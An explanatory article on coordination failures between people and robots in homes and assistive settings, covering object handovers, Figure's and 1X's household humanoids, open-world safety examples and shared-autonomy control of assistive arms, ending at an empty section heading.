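# Coordination failures between people and household robots, assistive devices and automated vehicles: safety, trust and assurance

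## What is a coordination failure between a person and a robot?

For most of their history, industrial robots worked behind fences, and people outside the fence did not need to know what the machine would do next. Engineers design collaborative robots to work in the same space as people, without a fence. Machines now also move through homes, help disabled and older people with everyday tasks, and drive on public roads. *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (Pagliarani, Stölzle and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 50 million Roomba vacuum cleaners have operated in private homes, and names Tesla, Figure, Sunday Robotics and 1X among the companies developing robots for homes and workplaces.

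When no fence separates a person from a machine, safety depends partly on how well they anticipate each other. A coordination failure is a bad outcome that arises because a person and a machine act on incompatible expectations of each other. It can happen in ordinary situations where nothing malfunctions, as in the following three examples. A woman steps back from the stove with a hot pan as a robot passes behind her, on a path its software planned on the assumption that she would stand still. A man who cannot lift a spoon is eating with the help of a robotic arm when he turns to answer his daughter, and the next spoonful lands on his cheek. A driverless car slows down at a crossing. The pedestrian takes this as an invitation to walk, but the car's software classifies her pause at the kerb as waiting, and both set off at the same time.

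### Teams, loosely speaking

Researchers study such pairings under the name of human-AI teaming. Hughes and Habli (2026), in *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?*, define it broadly as one or more people and one or more AI systems working together interdependently towards a shared goal. The man and the feeding arm fit this definition well, but the pedestrian and the car at the crossing do not, since they share no task beyond getting past each other unharmed. Klein, Feltovich and colleagues (2004), in *Common Ground and Coordination in Joint Activity*, met the same difficulty with motorists, who depend on each other at high speed although they have never met and form no team. For machines that share a space or a task with people, the useful part of the definition is interdependence. Human-AI teaming then means any arrangement in which what the person can safely or usefully do next depends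 on what the machine does, and the reverse.

Researchers still dispute the separate question of whether such a machine deserves to be called a teammate, according to *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?* (2026). Calling it one does not guarantee good results either. The same work cites a finding that combinations of people and AI performed worse, on average, than the better of the two alone.

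The looseness of the term makes it harder to learn about robots in particular. When Hughes and Habli classified 54 experiments on human-AI teams, the most common arrangement was one person and one AI system trying to win a game. In 18 experiments, the person's role was to accept or reject the system's recommendation. Only 17 gave the AI a task that involved movement, which Hughes and Habli define broadly enough to include steering an avatar around a map. Much of what researchers have learned about "human-AI teams" may therefore have little bearing on what happens when a person and a machine are both holding the same object.

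### Where the boundary runs

A machine has expectations only in the sense that its software contains a human model, an internal prediction of what a person wants or will do next. The model can be an elaborate learned predictor or a single number. In *How do Humans take an Object from a Robot* (2025), a robot handed people objects that it had failed to put on a shelf. It opened its gripper when the person pulled with a force of 3 newtons, roughly the weight of a 300-gram object. If the person did not pull that hard, it let go anyway 10 seconds after asking them to take the object. These rules build in the assumptions that anyone who pulls that hard has a firm hold and that 10 seconds is long enough for anyone to take the object.

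People can also come to harm around robots in ways that involve no such guess. In a component fault, a part stops working as designed. A robot lacks skill if it could not do the job even with a perfectly predictable partner, for example because it cannot keep a full cup upright. Misuse is knowingly putting the machine to a use that its makers excluded, and an attack is a deliberate attempt to make it misbehave. Disagreement is also distinct from a coordination failure. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) reserves the word miscoordination for agents that have the same objective and still cannot align their behaviour, and treats clashing objectives as conflict, though it allows that miscoordination also occurs where objectives only partly overlap. A patient who clamps her mouth shut because she does not want to eat is in conflict with whoever programmed the feeding arm, and predicting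 her head movements better would not resolve that conflict.

A robot can be skilled at manipulation and still coordinate poorly with a person. In tests with *HRIBench* (2026), a benchmark for human-robot collaboration, robots that handled an object jointly with a person often failed even though they were attempting the right manipulation, because they reacted too early or too late, or fell out of step. *HABIT* (2026) introduces a training dataset for robots that work around people. In its tests, when the robot's work and the person's were tightly coupled, the most common failure was that the robot began the next step before the person had finished theirs. A robot working alone cannot make this mistake, so a high success rate at solo manipulation does not rule it out. Both sets of tests measured failed tasks rather than injuries, so they show how coordination fails but not how often anyone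 is hurt.

### One hot mug

Suppose a robot brings a mug of hot coffee to a woman in an armchair. *Object Handovers* (Ortenzi, Cosgun and colleagues, 2020) concludes from earlier experiments that when one person hands an object to another, the giver is responsible for the object's safety and the receiver for the timing of the transfer. A good giver presents the handle and holds on until the receiver has a stable grasp. *A Multimodal Data Set of Human Handovers* (2023) recommends that robots aim for a transfer time of about half a second and let go more slowly when the object is heavy, as most people do.

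The grip can also open too early. If the woman touches the mug to turn the handle towards her and the force exceeds the pull threshold, the gripper releases the mug before she is holding it. She expected the robot to keep hold until she had the mug, but under its release rule, a pull that strong counted as evidence that she already had it. This is a coordination failure even though every motor and sensor worked correctly. Engineers can easily build in this error because the robot can measure the forces on the mug but not how firmly the person is gripping it. Ortenzi and colleagues describe attempts to fix this, including a machine-learning method that distinguishes a deliberate pull from a push, a hold or an accidental knock.

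The robot might also guess the wrong hand and present the mug on her right, with the handle turned for a right-handed grasp, when a stroke has weakened that arm. She reaches across with her left hand and touches the hot side of the mug. This is also a coordination failure, because the robot's model of her was wrong. If the robot had picked the correct hand but its arm had been unable to turn the mug round, the failure would be a lack of skill.

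In a third version, she is the one who misjudges. She sees the mug arrive, turns away to put down her book, and expects the robot to wait, as her son would. The robot's timer opens the gripper after ten seconds. This is also a coordination failure, because her expectation and the robot's rule were incompatible. A manufacturer might call it user error, but her expectation is normal among people, and she had no reason to revise it unless somebody had told her about the timer. If she had known about the timer and left the mug in the gripper to see what would happen, it would be misuse.

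Finally, the gripper motor fails and the mug drops. The burn may be just as bad, but this is a component fault, because the woman and the robot's designers both expected the gripper to hold the mug until she took it. In a coordination failure, the two sides rely on incompatible things. Asking whether better foresight would have prevented the harm doesn't distinguish the two kinds of failure, since a woman who foresaw the motor failure would also have escaped the burn.

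A fault can also lead to a coordination failure. If the motor jams with the mug still in the gripper, and the arm gives no sign of it, she may tug at the mug and spill the coffee over herself. Klein, Woods and colleagues (2004), in *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a Team Player in Joint Human-Agent Activity*, list as a basic requirement of joint work that a party who drops out must signal this to the others.

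### What each side has to predict

The mug handover can fail in many ways because each partner has to get several things right about the other. The robot has to judge the woman's goal, since she may want to drink now or may want the coffee on the side table. It also has to predict when she will take the weight. The two may confuse who is giving and who is receiving, for instance if she is holding out an empty cup for the robot to take away. The robot also needs to estimate her ability, since a full mug may be too much for a sore wrist. Klein, Feltovich and colleagues add that partners should know about each other's fatigue, time pressure and competing priorities, all of which can change within an afternoon.

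The woman faces the same problem in reverse, often with less information. Pagliarani and colleagues point out that an assistive arm can carry out its task correctly without showing whether it is about to hand over a cup or set it down. A pause may mean caution, a change of plan or a breakdown. People can often predict what a human partner will do by asking what they would do in the partner's place, but Klein, Woods and colleagues warned that this usually works badly with machines.

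Klein, Woods and colleagues argued that the more a system adapts to a person, the harder that person may find it to predict, so an adaptive robot may not solve all these problems. They gave no measurements and were writing long before today's learning systems. Still, the benefits of any adaptive robot have to outweigh this drawback. If the woman learns to reach early because the robot is slow, while the robot learns to speed up because she reaches early, each may end up prepared for the other's old behaviour.

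### Strangers

People who have never met coordinate fairly well because they share conventions. A convention is an arbitrary but shared way of doing a joint task, such as a rule for who passes first in a corridor. Klein, Feltovich and colleagues distinguish it from precedent, the habits that partners develop while doing something together. An old couple passing cups across a kitchen can rely on both, but two strangers have only convention. A robot may not have learned human conventions, and its training may also have given it conventions that no human shares, which is a known hazard of self-play (training an agent with copies of itself as partners).

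An unfamiliar partner is a person the machine has not worked with before and whose behaviour was not in its training or testing data. An old man may reach more slowly than the young volunteers in a laboratory, and a force sensor can register a tremor as a pull. Someone brought up to receive things with both hands puts a second hand where the software predicts none. Habits also differ between households, and a person in a bad mood may snatch. Pagliarani and colleagues propose separate safety limits for patients, visitors and staff for a hospital robot that hands out cups of water. The cautious limits would apply whenever the robot cannot identify the person in front of it.

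Familiarity also does not last by itself. A stroke or a few years of arthritis can make an owner's movements unlike any in the data the robot gathered about her. The robot can change too. Pagliarani and colleagues note that a learned control policy may improve while the user's understanding of it stays as it was after the first sessions.

### Trust, trustworthiness and two routes to harm

That picture governs how much the user relies on the robot. Trust is an attitude of the person, and Heron and Lau (2026), in *Trust in Autonomous Human-Robot Collaboration*, follow common usage in treating it as a willingness to rely on an agent under uncertainty and risk. Pagliarani and colleagues define trustworthiness, which is a property of the machine, as the extent to which its body, behaviour and signals support appropriate reliance in a given context.

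A robot's manner could raise people's trust in it without a matching gain in what they achieve together. Heron and Lau had people solve puzzles with a small talking robot that either answered only when asked or also offered help and encouragement unprompted. As long as spoken communication worked, people trusted the second version more, but overall accuracy on the tasks did not reliably differ. The study is weak evidence because it was a pilot with a modest sample and incomplete randomisation.

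Coordination failures can therefore harm people in two ways. The first is direct injury, as when the coffee lands in the woman's lap. The second is that the person later relies on the robot too much or too little. If the robot has handed her a mug safely thirty times, she may stop watching the gripper, or assume that because it picks things up well, it must release them equally well. If it has scalded her once, she may never use it again, even for jobs it does well. Pagliarani and colleagues consider too much confidence the worse error, because it can lead to physical contact the person did not anticipate, while too little leaves useful capabilities unused. That seems right for most owners of a household robot, but less obviously so for somebody who cannot get a drink without the machine.

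## What can go wrong with a robot in the home?

Robots can now do some chores in homes they have never entered, though not reliably. In September 2026 the American company Figure tested Helix 2.5, the neural network that controls its humanoid robot. Adcock (2026), the company's chief executive, wrote that Figure had rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area for the test and that the robot worked in them "without any new training". It had to collect toys from a living room, fold towels and make beds.

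Infobae's *Crean un robot humanoide que dobla perfecto toallas, hace la cama* (2026) describes strict rules for tests of Figure's household robot. The robot had to put 13 to 15 scattered toys in a basket, with at most a minute for each. A towel counted as folded only if its four corners lay within about an inch of each other. There was no partial credit, and a run failed if anyone had to step in for safety. Figure used one fixed version of the network for each chore and did not adjust it between homes.

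Figure calls this a zero-shot test because the homes and the objects in them were new to the robot, but the company's engineers had already trained it on the three chores elsewhere. The test did not measure zero-shot coordination, which means cooperating with a new partner without practice, because none of the chores involves a partner.

The robot completed 237 of 420 attempts (56%), according to Леви's commentary for the Russian newspaper Kommersant, *Подход Figure строится на предварительном обучении*. Figure compared this with a second network that had the same design and was trained on the same chores, but without first training on Index, the company's collection of videos of people going about everyday activities. It succeeded in about 9% of attempts. *免特訓直接上工！美打掃機器人親民價比鐘點工便宜 鋪床摺衣都行*, from the Taiwanese outlet NOWnews, gives the robot's results by chore: 67% for beds, 62% for towels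 and 40% for toys.

The low score for toys is partly due to how the task is scored. If a room holds 14 toys and mistakes are independent, a robot that puts away each toy 94% of the time will clear the whole room only about 40% of the time. Many owners would be happy with 13 of the 14 toys put away. But an owner who assumes the floor is clear and walks across it in the dark can still fall over the remaining toy.

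These are company figures that have not been independently peer reviewed, as Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes* points out. They are still more informative than most robot videos. The Decoder's *figure ai shows robot that really puts its hip into dishwasher duty* noted that Figure gave no error rate or number of attempts when it showed an earlier version unloading and reloading a dishwasher in 61 consecutive actions. The new test's success rate for chores does not measure safety. A run that someone stopped to prevent an accident counts the same as a run with one toy left under the sofa, and a completed run could include a movement that would have knocked over a child.

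### The operator behind the cameras

In some homes, people may have to predict the behaviour of a human operator as well as the robot's. The Norwegian-American company 1X is selling a household humanoid called NEO for $20,000 or $499 a month. *Nagrali wideo o rękach robota. Twórcy 1X NEO mieli dobry powód* (Mielnik, 2026) reports that NEO will not be fully autonomous at first and that human operators will control it. The robot's hardware is ahead of its software. *Home robots can already walk* (Vargas, 2026) describes hands with touch sensing and force control, but adds that the robot still needs reliable autonomy before it can handle everyday chores.

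It is unclear whether any customer has received a NEO. 1X (2026) announced on 30 April that its Californian factory had started full-scale production. The company said the first robots were going to its own laboratory and internal home testing, and that it planned to ship to customers during 2026. In July, Mielnik expected NEO to reach American homes at the end of the year. On 9 October, Mchunu (2026) still described it as a product for pre-order in a personal blog post, *1X NEO Review (2026)*.

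Teleoperation, the control of a robot by a person at a distance, brings human judgement into the home. An operator who sees a woman turn away from a mug would probably wait to release it, as her son would, whereas a simple release timer would let it go. But she may not know whether a person or the software is in control. If she says "careful, that plate is hot", an operator can act on the warning, but the software may be unable to use it. Control could also pass from one to the other halfway through a job. Klein, Woods and colleagues require a party who drops out of joint work to signal that they are doing so, and this applies to an operator who disconnects while the robot is holding a pan.

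An operator also sees only what the robot's cameras show. A father who knows that a person is controlling the robot may assume the operator has noticed his daughter crouching beside its leg, as anyone standing in the room would. He is then less careful than he would be with a robot he thought could not see her. If she is outside the cameras' view, the operator may step the robot sideways into her.

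Delay causes a similar problem. Suppose the video takes a quarter of a second to reach the operator and the command takes another quarter to return. Even if the operator reacts instantly, the robot responds to a scene that is half a second old. At 1.4 metres per second, the walking speed that Mchunu quotes for NEO, it covers 70 centimetres in that time. People in the room cannot see this delay, and they may expect a human-shaped machine under human control to react as a person would.

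Some safety functions can work without a connection to a remote operator. 1X says that NEO's onboard computer runs safety-critical functions, so these should not have to wait for the operator. But an onboard check may also stop a movement that the operator has ordered, and the operator and household may not know why the robot has stopped.

Remote control also makes it harder to judge what a robot can do. A buyer can learn little about a robot's software from a video of it doing a chore if an operator was controlling the robot. The research organisation Epoch AI excluded scripted and teleoperated routines when it assessed robots on household, industrial and navigation tasks, because it wanted to know how capable autonomous robots are.

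### Cords, cloths and full cups

Even a robot that follows its safety rules exactly can cause harm if the rules do not fit the situation. In *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety*, Tsai, Lyu and colleagues (2026) argue that a household robot should keep meeting its safety requirements in situations its developers did not foresee, including when it cannot finish the job. They call this open-world safety. The paper works through three household examples and draws on other researchers' tests, but presents no new experiments.

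In the first example, somebody asks a robot to move a desk lamp. The lamp's cord is looped around the handle of a glass pitcher near the edge of the table. The robot plans a path on which its arm touches only the lamp, but when it moves the lamp, the cord pulls the pitcher to the floor. The robot has obeyed its rule against collisions, but the rule did not cover one object dragging another.

If the robot could not have detected the cord under any circumstances, it lacked skill. But the owner may have seen the cord and said nothing, assuming the robot would free it first, as any person would, while the software treated her request as permission to move the lamp along any clear path. That would be a coordination failure, because she and the robot interpreted the same sentence in incompatible ways. Tsai and colleagues propose that a robot that cannot tell where the cord runs should look from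 another angle or ask.

Some evidence that misreading a scene matters comes from 30 physical trials of a four-legged robot. The robot used a system called CORE, which works out from camera images where the robot must not go. The remaining failures came from misunderstanding the scene or putting the boundary in the wrong place. None came from the robot crossing a correctly placed boundary, so stricter enforcement would not have helped. Cameras also cannot supply every fact that safety depends on. A hot glass may look almost the same as a cold one, and a robot that cannot measure temperature could hand it over perfectly and still burn the person who takes it.

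The second example concerns a robot's record of what it has done. A robot wipes up washable paint with a dark cloth, and its owner calls it away while it is rinsing the cloth. Later, the owner asks it to wipe a light-coloured chair. The cloth is folded, so the robot cannot see whether any paint is left. If the software recorded the cloth as clean when the rinsing began, the robot will smear paint on the chair. The owner probably assumed it would remember the unfinished job, as a person would. Paint on a chair is minor damage, but the same mistake with a cloth full of bleach could injure someone.

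Tsai and colleagues want the restriction on the cloth to stay in force until the robot has evidence that this particular cloth is clean. Existing tools do only part of this. A monitor called Safety Chip tracks rules while a robot acts, but it relies on its information about the world being correct. SafeManip, a set of safety tests, includes a rule about cleaning contaminated tools before they touch a clean surface, but it gets the state of every object from a simulator, and a robot in a real kitchen has to work that out itself.

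In the third example, stopping is itself dangerous. A robot is carrying a container when a person steps into its path. Its usual emergency stop works when the container is empty but throws the contents towards the person when it is full. Tsai and colleagues cite a test in which a fixed robot arm carrying water stopped in 0.73 seconds, and the water tilted by 22.3 degrees and spilled. When the controller took the movement of the liquid into account, the arm needed 0.87 seconds to stop, and the tilt fell to 5.3 degrees. The test covered only one trajectory of a fixed arm, so the figures do not carry over to a walking humanoid, but they illustrate why a gentle stop has to begin earlier. A person who has seen the robot stop quickly with an empty cup may step in front of it just as confidently when the cup is full of coffee.

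Two terms from the paper distinguish these problems. Protection validity means that the limits the robot is applying still express the real safety requirement, given the present situation and what happened before. The lamp and the cloth are failures of validity. Protection viability means that the robot still has a way to stay within those limits. The robot with the full container may be applying the right limit, that it must not spill on anyone, but have already acted in a way that leaves it unable to avoid a spill.

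A robot can have validity or viability without the other, and restoring validity can reveal that viability is gone. Suppose a robot is carrying a cup that its software classifies as cold. As it approaches a man in an armchair, a sensor shows that the cup is hot. The robot's limits are now correct, but they rule out the sudden stop it was relying on, and there may be no room for a slow one. For the same reason, a safety filter, which checks each proposed action and blocks those that break a limit, needs a safe alternative to switch to.

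Tsai and colleagues argue that making robots more capable will not be enough to solve these problems. They accept that robots need good perception and memory, which improve with general ability, but point out that a robot can still behave safely or unsafely when it reaches the limit of what it can do. For example, a robot that cannot deliver a drink may still be able to put it down away from people, which they call safe non-completion. Their argument is convincing for present machines. Figure's robot failed in 44% of its attempts, so a household that owned one would often be left with a half-finished job.

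The harder difficulty, as Tsai and colleagues acknowledge, is that the robot must still have enough information, time and control to do something safe. It may lack these in a small kitchen with a child running through it. Their examples also cannot show how often cords, cloths and full cups would hurt anyone.

### Guessing the partner's next move

In a simulation published in October 2026, the work usually went worse when the robot was instructed to predict what the human would do next, although prediction seems a natural way to reduce such mismatches. In *Observe, Share, or Predict?*, Szlatincsán, Ziliotto and colleagues (2026) gave a simulated robot and a simulated human 1,000 household tasks, such as moving plates from a dining table to the kitchen. A language model chose the actions of each. The simulated human was a second copy of the planner that controlled the robot, with a few extra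 abilities such as cleaning objects and switching on appliances. The two could not send each other messages.

Szlatincsán and colleagues varied three things independently: whether each agent could see what its partner was doing when they were in the same room, whether the two pooled their knowledge of where objects were whenever they met, and whether the planner had to predict its partner's next action before choosing its own. They ran all eight combinations with four language models, which gave 16 comparisons between a planner that had to predict and an otherwise identical one that did not.

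Prediction lowered the success rate in 15 of the 16 comparisons, by 2.1 to 7.1 percentage points. DeepSeek V3.2, the most successful of the four models, had the largest drop, from 82.3% of tasks completed to 75.2%, when the agents had no shared information. Its drop was 2.4 points when the agents could see each other and pool what they knew. The only apparent gain, 1.9 points for the smallest model, could have been due to chance. In a further test with two of the models, both agents always had complete knowledge of the house and its objects, and prediction lowered success in all four comparisons.

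Poor predictions are part of the explanation. Even with complete knowledge of the house, the two models in that further test predicted the wrong type of next action more than half the time. Szlatincsán and colleagues suggest that the agents acted on these predictions and left jobs undone because they expected their partner to do them. In most comparisons, the agents that made predictions did less unnecessary work, which is consistent with this explanation, but the team did not test it directly. In a real kitchen, a robot might similarly leave a pan on a lit stove because it predicts that the woman beside it will take the pan off, while she leaves it there because she has asked the robot to do it.

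Letting the robot see what its partner was actually doing worked better. It reduced the share of unnecessary rearrangements from 38.2% to 28.1% for DeepSeek, and also reduced it for the other three models. In most runs, the robot still finished first and left the simulated human to work alone, although the robot had completed more than half of the subtasks. A robot that performs well on average could leave a disabled owner with the part of the job she finds hardest.

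The results support only a limited conclusion about homes. The team ran each setting once. The instruction to predict also made the prompts longer and came with a list of the partner's possible actions, so prediction may not account for the whole loss. The simulator carried out every chosen movement without physical error, and nobody could be hurt. None of the four models was among the strongest of late 2026. In the further test of two models, the larger one lost less than the smaller one when given complete knowledge of the house. It is also unclear whether people would be easier or harder to predict than a copy of the robot's own planner.

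A robot needs a model of the person for jobs such as handing over a mug. But Szlatincsán and colleagues recommend that robots confirm their predictions by observation before acting, and their results support this when the robot has time to look. For example, a robot at the stove can check whether someone has lifted the pan.

### Children, visitors and pets

The owner of a household robot has chosen to live with it and may have read the instructions. The robot also encounters people who have done neither, such as her grandson or a neighbour who drops in, as well as the dog. Most of them are also unfamiliar to the robot.

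Figure's robot did worst at toy collecting, a test that required it to put away every toy. In a family home, a two-year-old may still be playing with one, or may take the robot's outstretched hand as the start of a game and grab a block just as the gripper closes on it. The software would need to recognise that this toy is no longer part of the job, because a child that young cannot be expected to understand how it works.

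Appearance can mislead parents too. According to the manufacturer's figures that Mchunu collected, NEO weighs about 30 kilograms, roughly as much as a nine-year-old. It has a soft body under a washable cover, which a parent may reasonably take as a sign that the robot is safe to cuddle. The padding may soften a bump, but it does little to protect a toddler who pulls at the robot's leg and brings it down on herself.

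Visitors may give a robot orders that conflict with its owner's. Tsai and colleagues imagine a homeowner who bars the robot from one room but lets a guest ask it to fetch things from elsewhere. If the guest asks it to enter the forbidden room, the robot should treat this as a request, not as a change to the owner's rule. Current vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and spoken or written instructions into movements, do not generally make this distinction. Tsai and colleagues argue that adding the owner's rule to the model's standing instructions would not be enough, because nothing guarantees that the rule will take priority over the next request.

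A visitor may also not know that the robot has an operator, and only the household can tell her. She may undress in front of a machine when she would not in front of a stranger. Szlatincsán and colleagues, whose simulated robot benefited from watching its partner, recognise that such monitoring intrudes on people at home. They suggest recording only coarse facts, such as that someone is walking in the hallway, processing them on the robot without storing them, and letting the user switch the function off. A visitor would have to ask the user to switch it off.

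No one can explain to a pet what a robot is about to do. A cat may settle where the robot is about to step, and a dog may jump at a hand that is holding food. Tsai and colleagues point out that a rule against spilling hot drinks on people can leave out the dog. They also note that ISO 13482, the international safety standard for personal care robots, covers hazards to domestic animals where relevant. A pet can also cause a person to be injured, for example if it startles the robot's owner as she takes a hot cup from the gripper.

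### The missing injury data

Nobody yet knows how often humanoid robots injure people at home. Figure does not sell its robot to households, and NEO's deliveries remain unconfirmed, so there are hardly any household users from whom to calculate a rate. The tens of millions of robot vacuum cleaners in use are a poor guide because a vacuum cleaner cannot drop a pan or fall on someone from standing height.

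Allegations about what household robots could do are no substitute for injury data. In November 2025 Robert Gruendel, Figure's former head of product safety, sued the company, alleging that it had dismissed him after he warned executives that its robots were strong enough to fracture a human skull. Figure rejected the allegations and said it had dismissed him for poor performance. The skull claim is one party's statement in an employment dispute. It also concerns the force a robot can exert, while an injury rate would depend on how often robots hit people with that force.

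Accidents at public shows would not fill the gap either, because a count of them would be a poor guide to the risk of a handover in a kitchen. A humanoid that dances to a fixed script may not respond to the audience at all. If it strikes a spectator who has leaned in for a photograph, she may have expected it to see her, while the routine was designed for an empty stage. That mismatch is a crude coordination failure, and a barrier would prevent it. A barrier cannot be the solution in a home, because a household robot has to come within reach of people to be useful.

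Useful household data would have to include the hours robots spend near people, harmless contacts and near misses as well as injuries, and whether the software or an operator was in control each time. Tsai and colleagues add two rules for physical tests. If a person steps in to prevent harm, the testers should report a rescue and not credit the robot with avoiding the accident. They should also not present measurements such as force or spilled water as direct evidence about injuries.

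Even a complete hospital record of a scald involving a household robot would often not show whether a component fault or a coordination failure caused the injury. To find out, an investigator would need the robot's log and the injured person's account of what she expected the robot to do.

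## What can go wrong when a robot assists a disabled person?

Someone with a high spinal cord injury may be unable to step back, call out or push a robot's arm away when it moves somewhere they do not want, particularly during a meal. In *Lessons Learned from Designing and Evaluating a Robot-assisted Feeding System*, Nanavati, Gordon and colleagues had six people with motor impairments eat with a robotic arm. One controlled it by voice and another with a joystick in his mouth, and neither could give it commands while talking or chewing. Both were therefore unable to use their normal controls for much of the meal, even though the fork kept returning to their faces.

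A disabled user may also depend on the robot several times a day. All six needed other people's help to eat, though two could sometimes feed themselves. If one of them switched the robot off because it made them nervous, they might have to wait for somebody to feed them. They therefore have more reason than most owners to put up with a robot they distrust. Being fed by another person can also be unpleasant. Tyler Schrenk, who was paralysed and helped design the system, said he was so uncomfortable with other people feeding him that he would not eat.

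### How a person and a robot share control

A robotic arm mounted on a wheelchair can have seven joints, while its user's joystick may offer only two or three directions of movement. *Point and Go* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual solution, mode switching. The user moves the gripper in one mode, turns it in another, and keeps switching between them, which is slow and takes concentration.

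To reduce the work of controlling a robot arm, engineers use shared autonomy, in which the arm combines the person's commands with movements chosen by its software. *Toward Zero-Shot User Intent Recognition in Shared Autonomy* (Belsare, Karimi and colleagues, 2025) presents a simple system of this kind.

Suppose a man with weak hands wants his pill box, which stands to the right of a cup. The software first has to infer which of the two he wants. It gives each object a confidence score, made up of 70% nearness to the gripper and 30% agreement between his push on the joystick and the direction of the object. It then picks the object with the higher score and works out a movement straight towards it. Finally, it combines this movement with his command:

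u = (1 − a)·u_human + a·u_robot

Here u_human is the velocity he commands, u_robot is the velocity the software computes, and u is the arm's resulting velocity. The number a is the robot's share of control. At a = 0 the man steers alone, and at a = 1 his joystick has no effect. The rule that sets a is called arbitration. In this system a rises with the software's confidence, but Belsare and colleagues capped it at 0.8 so that the user always has some influence.

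If the man's hand drifts to the left as he begins, the gripper moves towards the cup, the cup's score goes up, and a climbs to 0.8. He notices and pushes the joystick all the way to the right. If full speed to the right is +1 and full speed to the left is −1, the arm's velocity is 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × (−1) = −0.6, so the arm still moves left at 60% of full speed. This is a coordination failure because he expects the arm to follow the joystick, but the software is steering it towards a cup he doesn't want.

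When the user pushes the joystick all the way, the arm reverses direction only if a, the robot's share of control, falls below one half. If the user can push it only halfway, a must fall below one third. The same setting therefore gives a weaker person less power to correct the robot.

The longer the software takes to change its inference, the longer the arm resists. Suppose the gripper is 5 centimetres from the cup and 35 from the pill box, and the nearness part of the score is e^(−d), where d is the distance in metres. If he pushes fully to the right, the cup scores 0.37 and the pill box 0.79, so the software switches to the pill box and the arm moves with him. But if he can manage only a quarter of a full push, and the software does not rescale it, the cup scores 0.59 and the pill box 0.57, so the robot's command still points at the cup. Belsare and colleagues chose these weights after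 a small pilot study, partly so that users could correct the arm, but weights that suit some users may not suit others with different hand control.

Shared-autonomy software can't help a user reach a pill box that is missing from its list of possible targets. In tests with 18 people, Belsare and colleagues found that shared autonomy with a wrong or incomplete list frustrated users and hindered their work. The researchers' own version builds the list using images from a camera on the robot's arm. It did as well as a system that had the correct list from the start, and took less effort than steering unaided. But depth cameras work poorly at very close range, so the system does not update its list there. If a carer moves the pill box at the last moment, the arm may continue towards the box's old position.

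Letting go of the joystick does not always stop the arm either. In this system, a user who gives no input passes control to the robot, so at a = 0.8 the arm would keep moving towards the cup. Collier, Narayan and Admoni (2025), in *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy*, built an arm that moves only while the user is operating the joystick. Someone who had learned to stop that arm by letting go might not expect the other one to keep moving. The 2025 design has a different drawback, because the joystick sets the speed and the blend sets only the direction. If the software had the wrong target and a large share of control, a user who pushed harder to correct the arm would make it move faster in the wrong direction.

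People who cannot use a joystick may control an arm with their eyes, which gives the software more chances to infer the wrong goal. *Eye-Tracking-Driven Shared Control for Robotic Arms* (Fischer-Janzen, Wendt and colleagues, 2026) describes the Midas touch problem, in which the system treats a passing glance as a selection. In the example above, the man might look at the cup only because his daughter is standing behind it. The paper also cites a person who pointed out that he might look at an interviewer while thinking about the bottle behind her. Tiredness, drooping eyelids or a squint can make the tracking less accurate, and these are likely to be more common among people who need such a device than among those who test it.

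The same formula can steer a powered wheelchair, with the joystick giving u_human and the software giving u_robot. A wrong inference moves the user's whole body. If she is driving towards a light switch beside a door and the software infers that she wants to go through the doorway, she may have to fight the chair to stay in the room. A chair and an arm can also be used together, as in a test cited by Fischer-Janzen and colleagues in which people opened a drawer by holding its handle with the robotic arm and reversing the wheelchair. If the gripper released the handle a moment early, the chair could roll back further than the user intended. The studies of arms discussed here did not test assisted driving, so they don't show how often these failures would happen.

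### When the robot infers the right goal

Even a correct inference can make the user feel less in control. Collier and colleagues measured this with 24 people, who used a joystick to steer a robot arm towards a small can. The assistance level, a, was 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1, and participants did not know which. After grasping the can at each level, they rated four statements on a five-point scale, including one that the arm moved "as if it was obeying my will". Their average rating was the score for sense of agency, the experience of controlling events through one's own actions. The researchers measured task performance by the length of the gripper's path, where shorter was better.

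As the assistance level rose, the paths became shorter and people felt less in control. Across the 120 rated grasps, people tended to feel more in control on the longer, less efficient paths (the correlation between agency score and path length was 0.52). The assistance level had a large effect on the four ratings. By a common conversion of the test statistics (Kruskal-Wallis H, between 51 and 77), it accounted for roughly 43% to 65% of the variation in people's ranked answers. Most of the change came in the middle of the range, with no reliable difference between levels of 0 and 0.25, or between 0.75 and 1.

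Each person contributed five ratings, but the tests treated all 120 as independent, so the results are less certain than the very small p-values suggest. The gain in performance was almost guaranteed, because the software already had the correct target and always steered straight for it. The loss of agency is more informative, because people felt less in control even though the robot never had the wrong target.

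In a second part of the study, participants could set the level of assistance, a, themselves with a dial while they picked up a bottle or a golf ball. They left the dial alone in two thirds of the 192 trials. In just over half of trials, the average level was at or near 0.5, where the dial started, so these trials are weak evidence of what people preferred. About 20% of trials were close to full autonomy and 5% had no assistance at all. Collier and colleagues suspect that using the dial during a grasp took too much attention. If so, an adjustable setting may not let users correct a robot's wrong inference in time, since they would have to find the dial while the arm was moving.

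Collier and colleagues also suggest that a robot could estimate part of the loss of agency as it happens, from the angle between the user's command and the arm's movement. The angle was larger when people felt less in control. It would be 180 degrees for the man pushing right while the arm goes left. In principle, the arm could reduce *a* whenever the angle stayed large, without him adjusting anything.

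How far this applies to disabled people is uncertain. Collier and colleagues recruited from a university's general pool of participants, and they warn that disabled people may experience agency differently. They cite an earlier study in which people with spinal cord injuries used an assistive arm for three weeks. Full autonomy took much less effort, but at the end participants were, on average, more satisfied with steering the arm themselves.

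One response is to make the robot easier to steer by hand. Wang and colleagues changed the joystick's directions to follow the way the gripper is pointing. The software does not infer the user's goal, so it cannot act on a wrong guess about it. In three kitchen tasks, people took an average of 77 seconds with the new controls and 112 seconds with the standard ones, and they switched modes a third less often with the new controls.

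But all 11 participants were non-disabled and aged between 22 and 28. In one of the new modes, the gripper turns when the user tilts the joystick and turns back when she releases it. To keep the gripper turned, she has to hold the joystick tilted while leaving the mode. A healthy student can do this easily, but someone with a tremor or a weak grip may not be able to. The automatic return, which made mistakes easy to undo, would then also undo movements she wanted. Most studies of eye-controlled arms also use non-disabled participants, according to Fischer-Janzen and colleagues, who list difficulties with recruitment and transport among the reasons. Such tests can find faults in the controls, but they cannot show how a person's strength or fatigue affects her ability to correct the arm.

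### Feeding robots leave the laboratory

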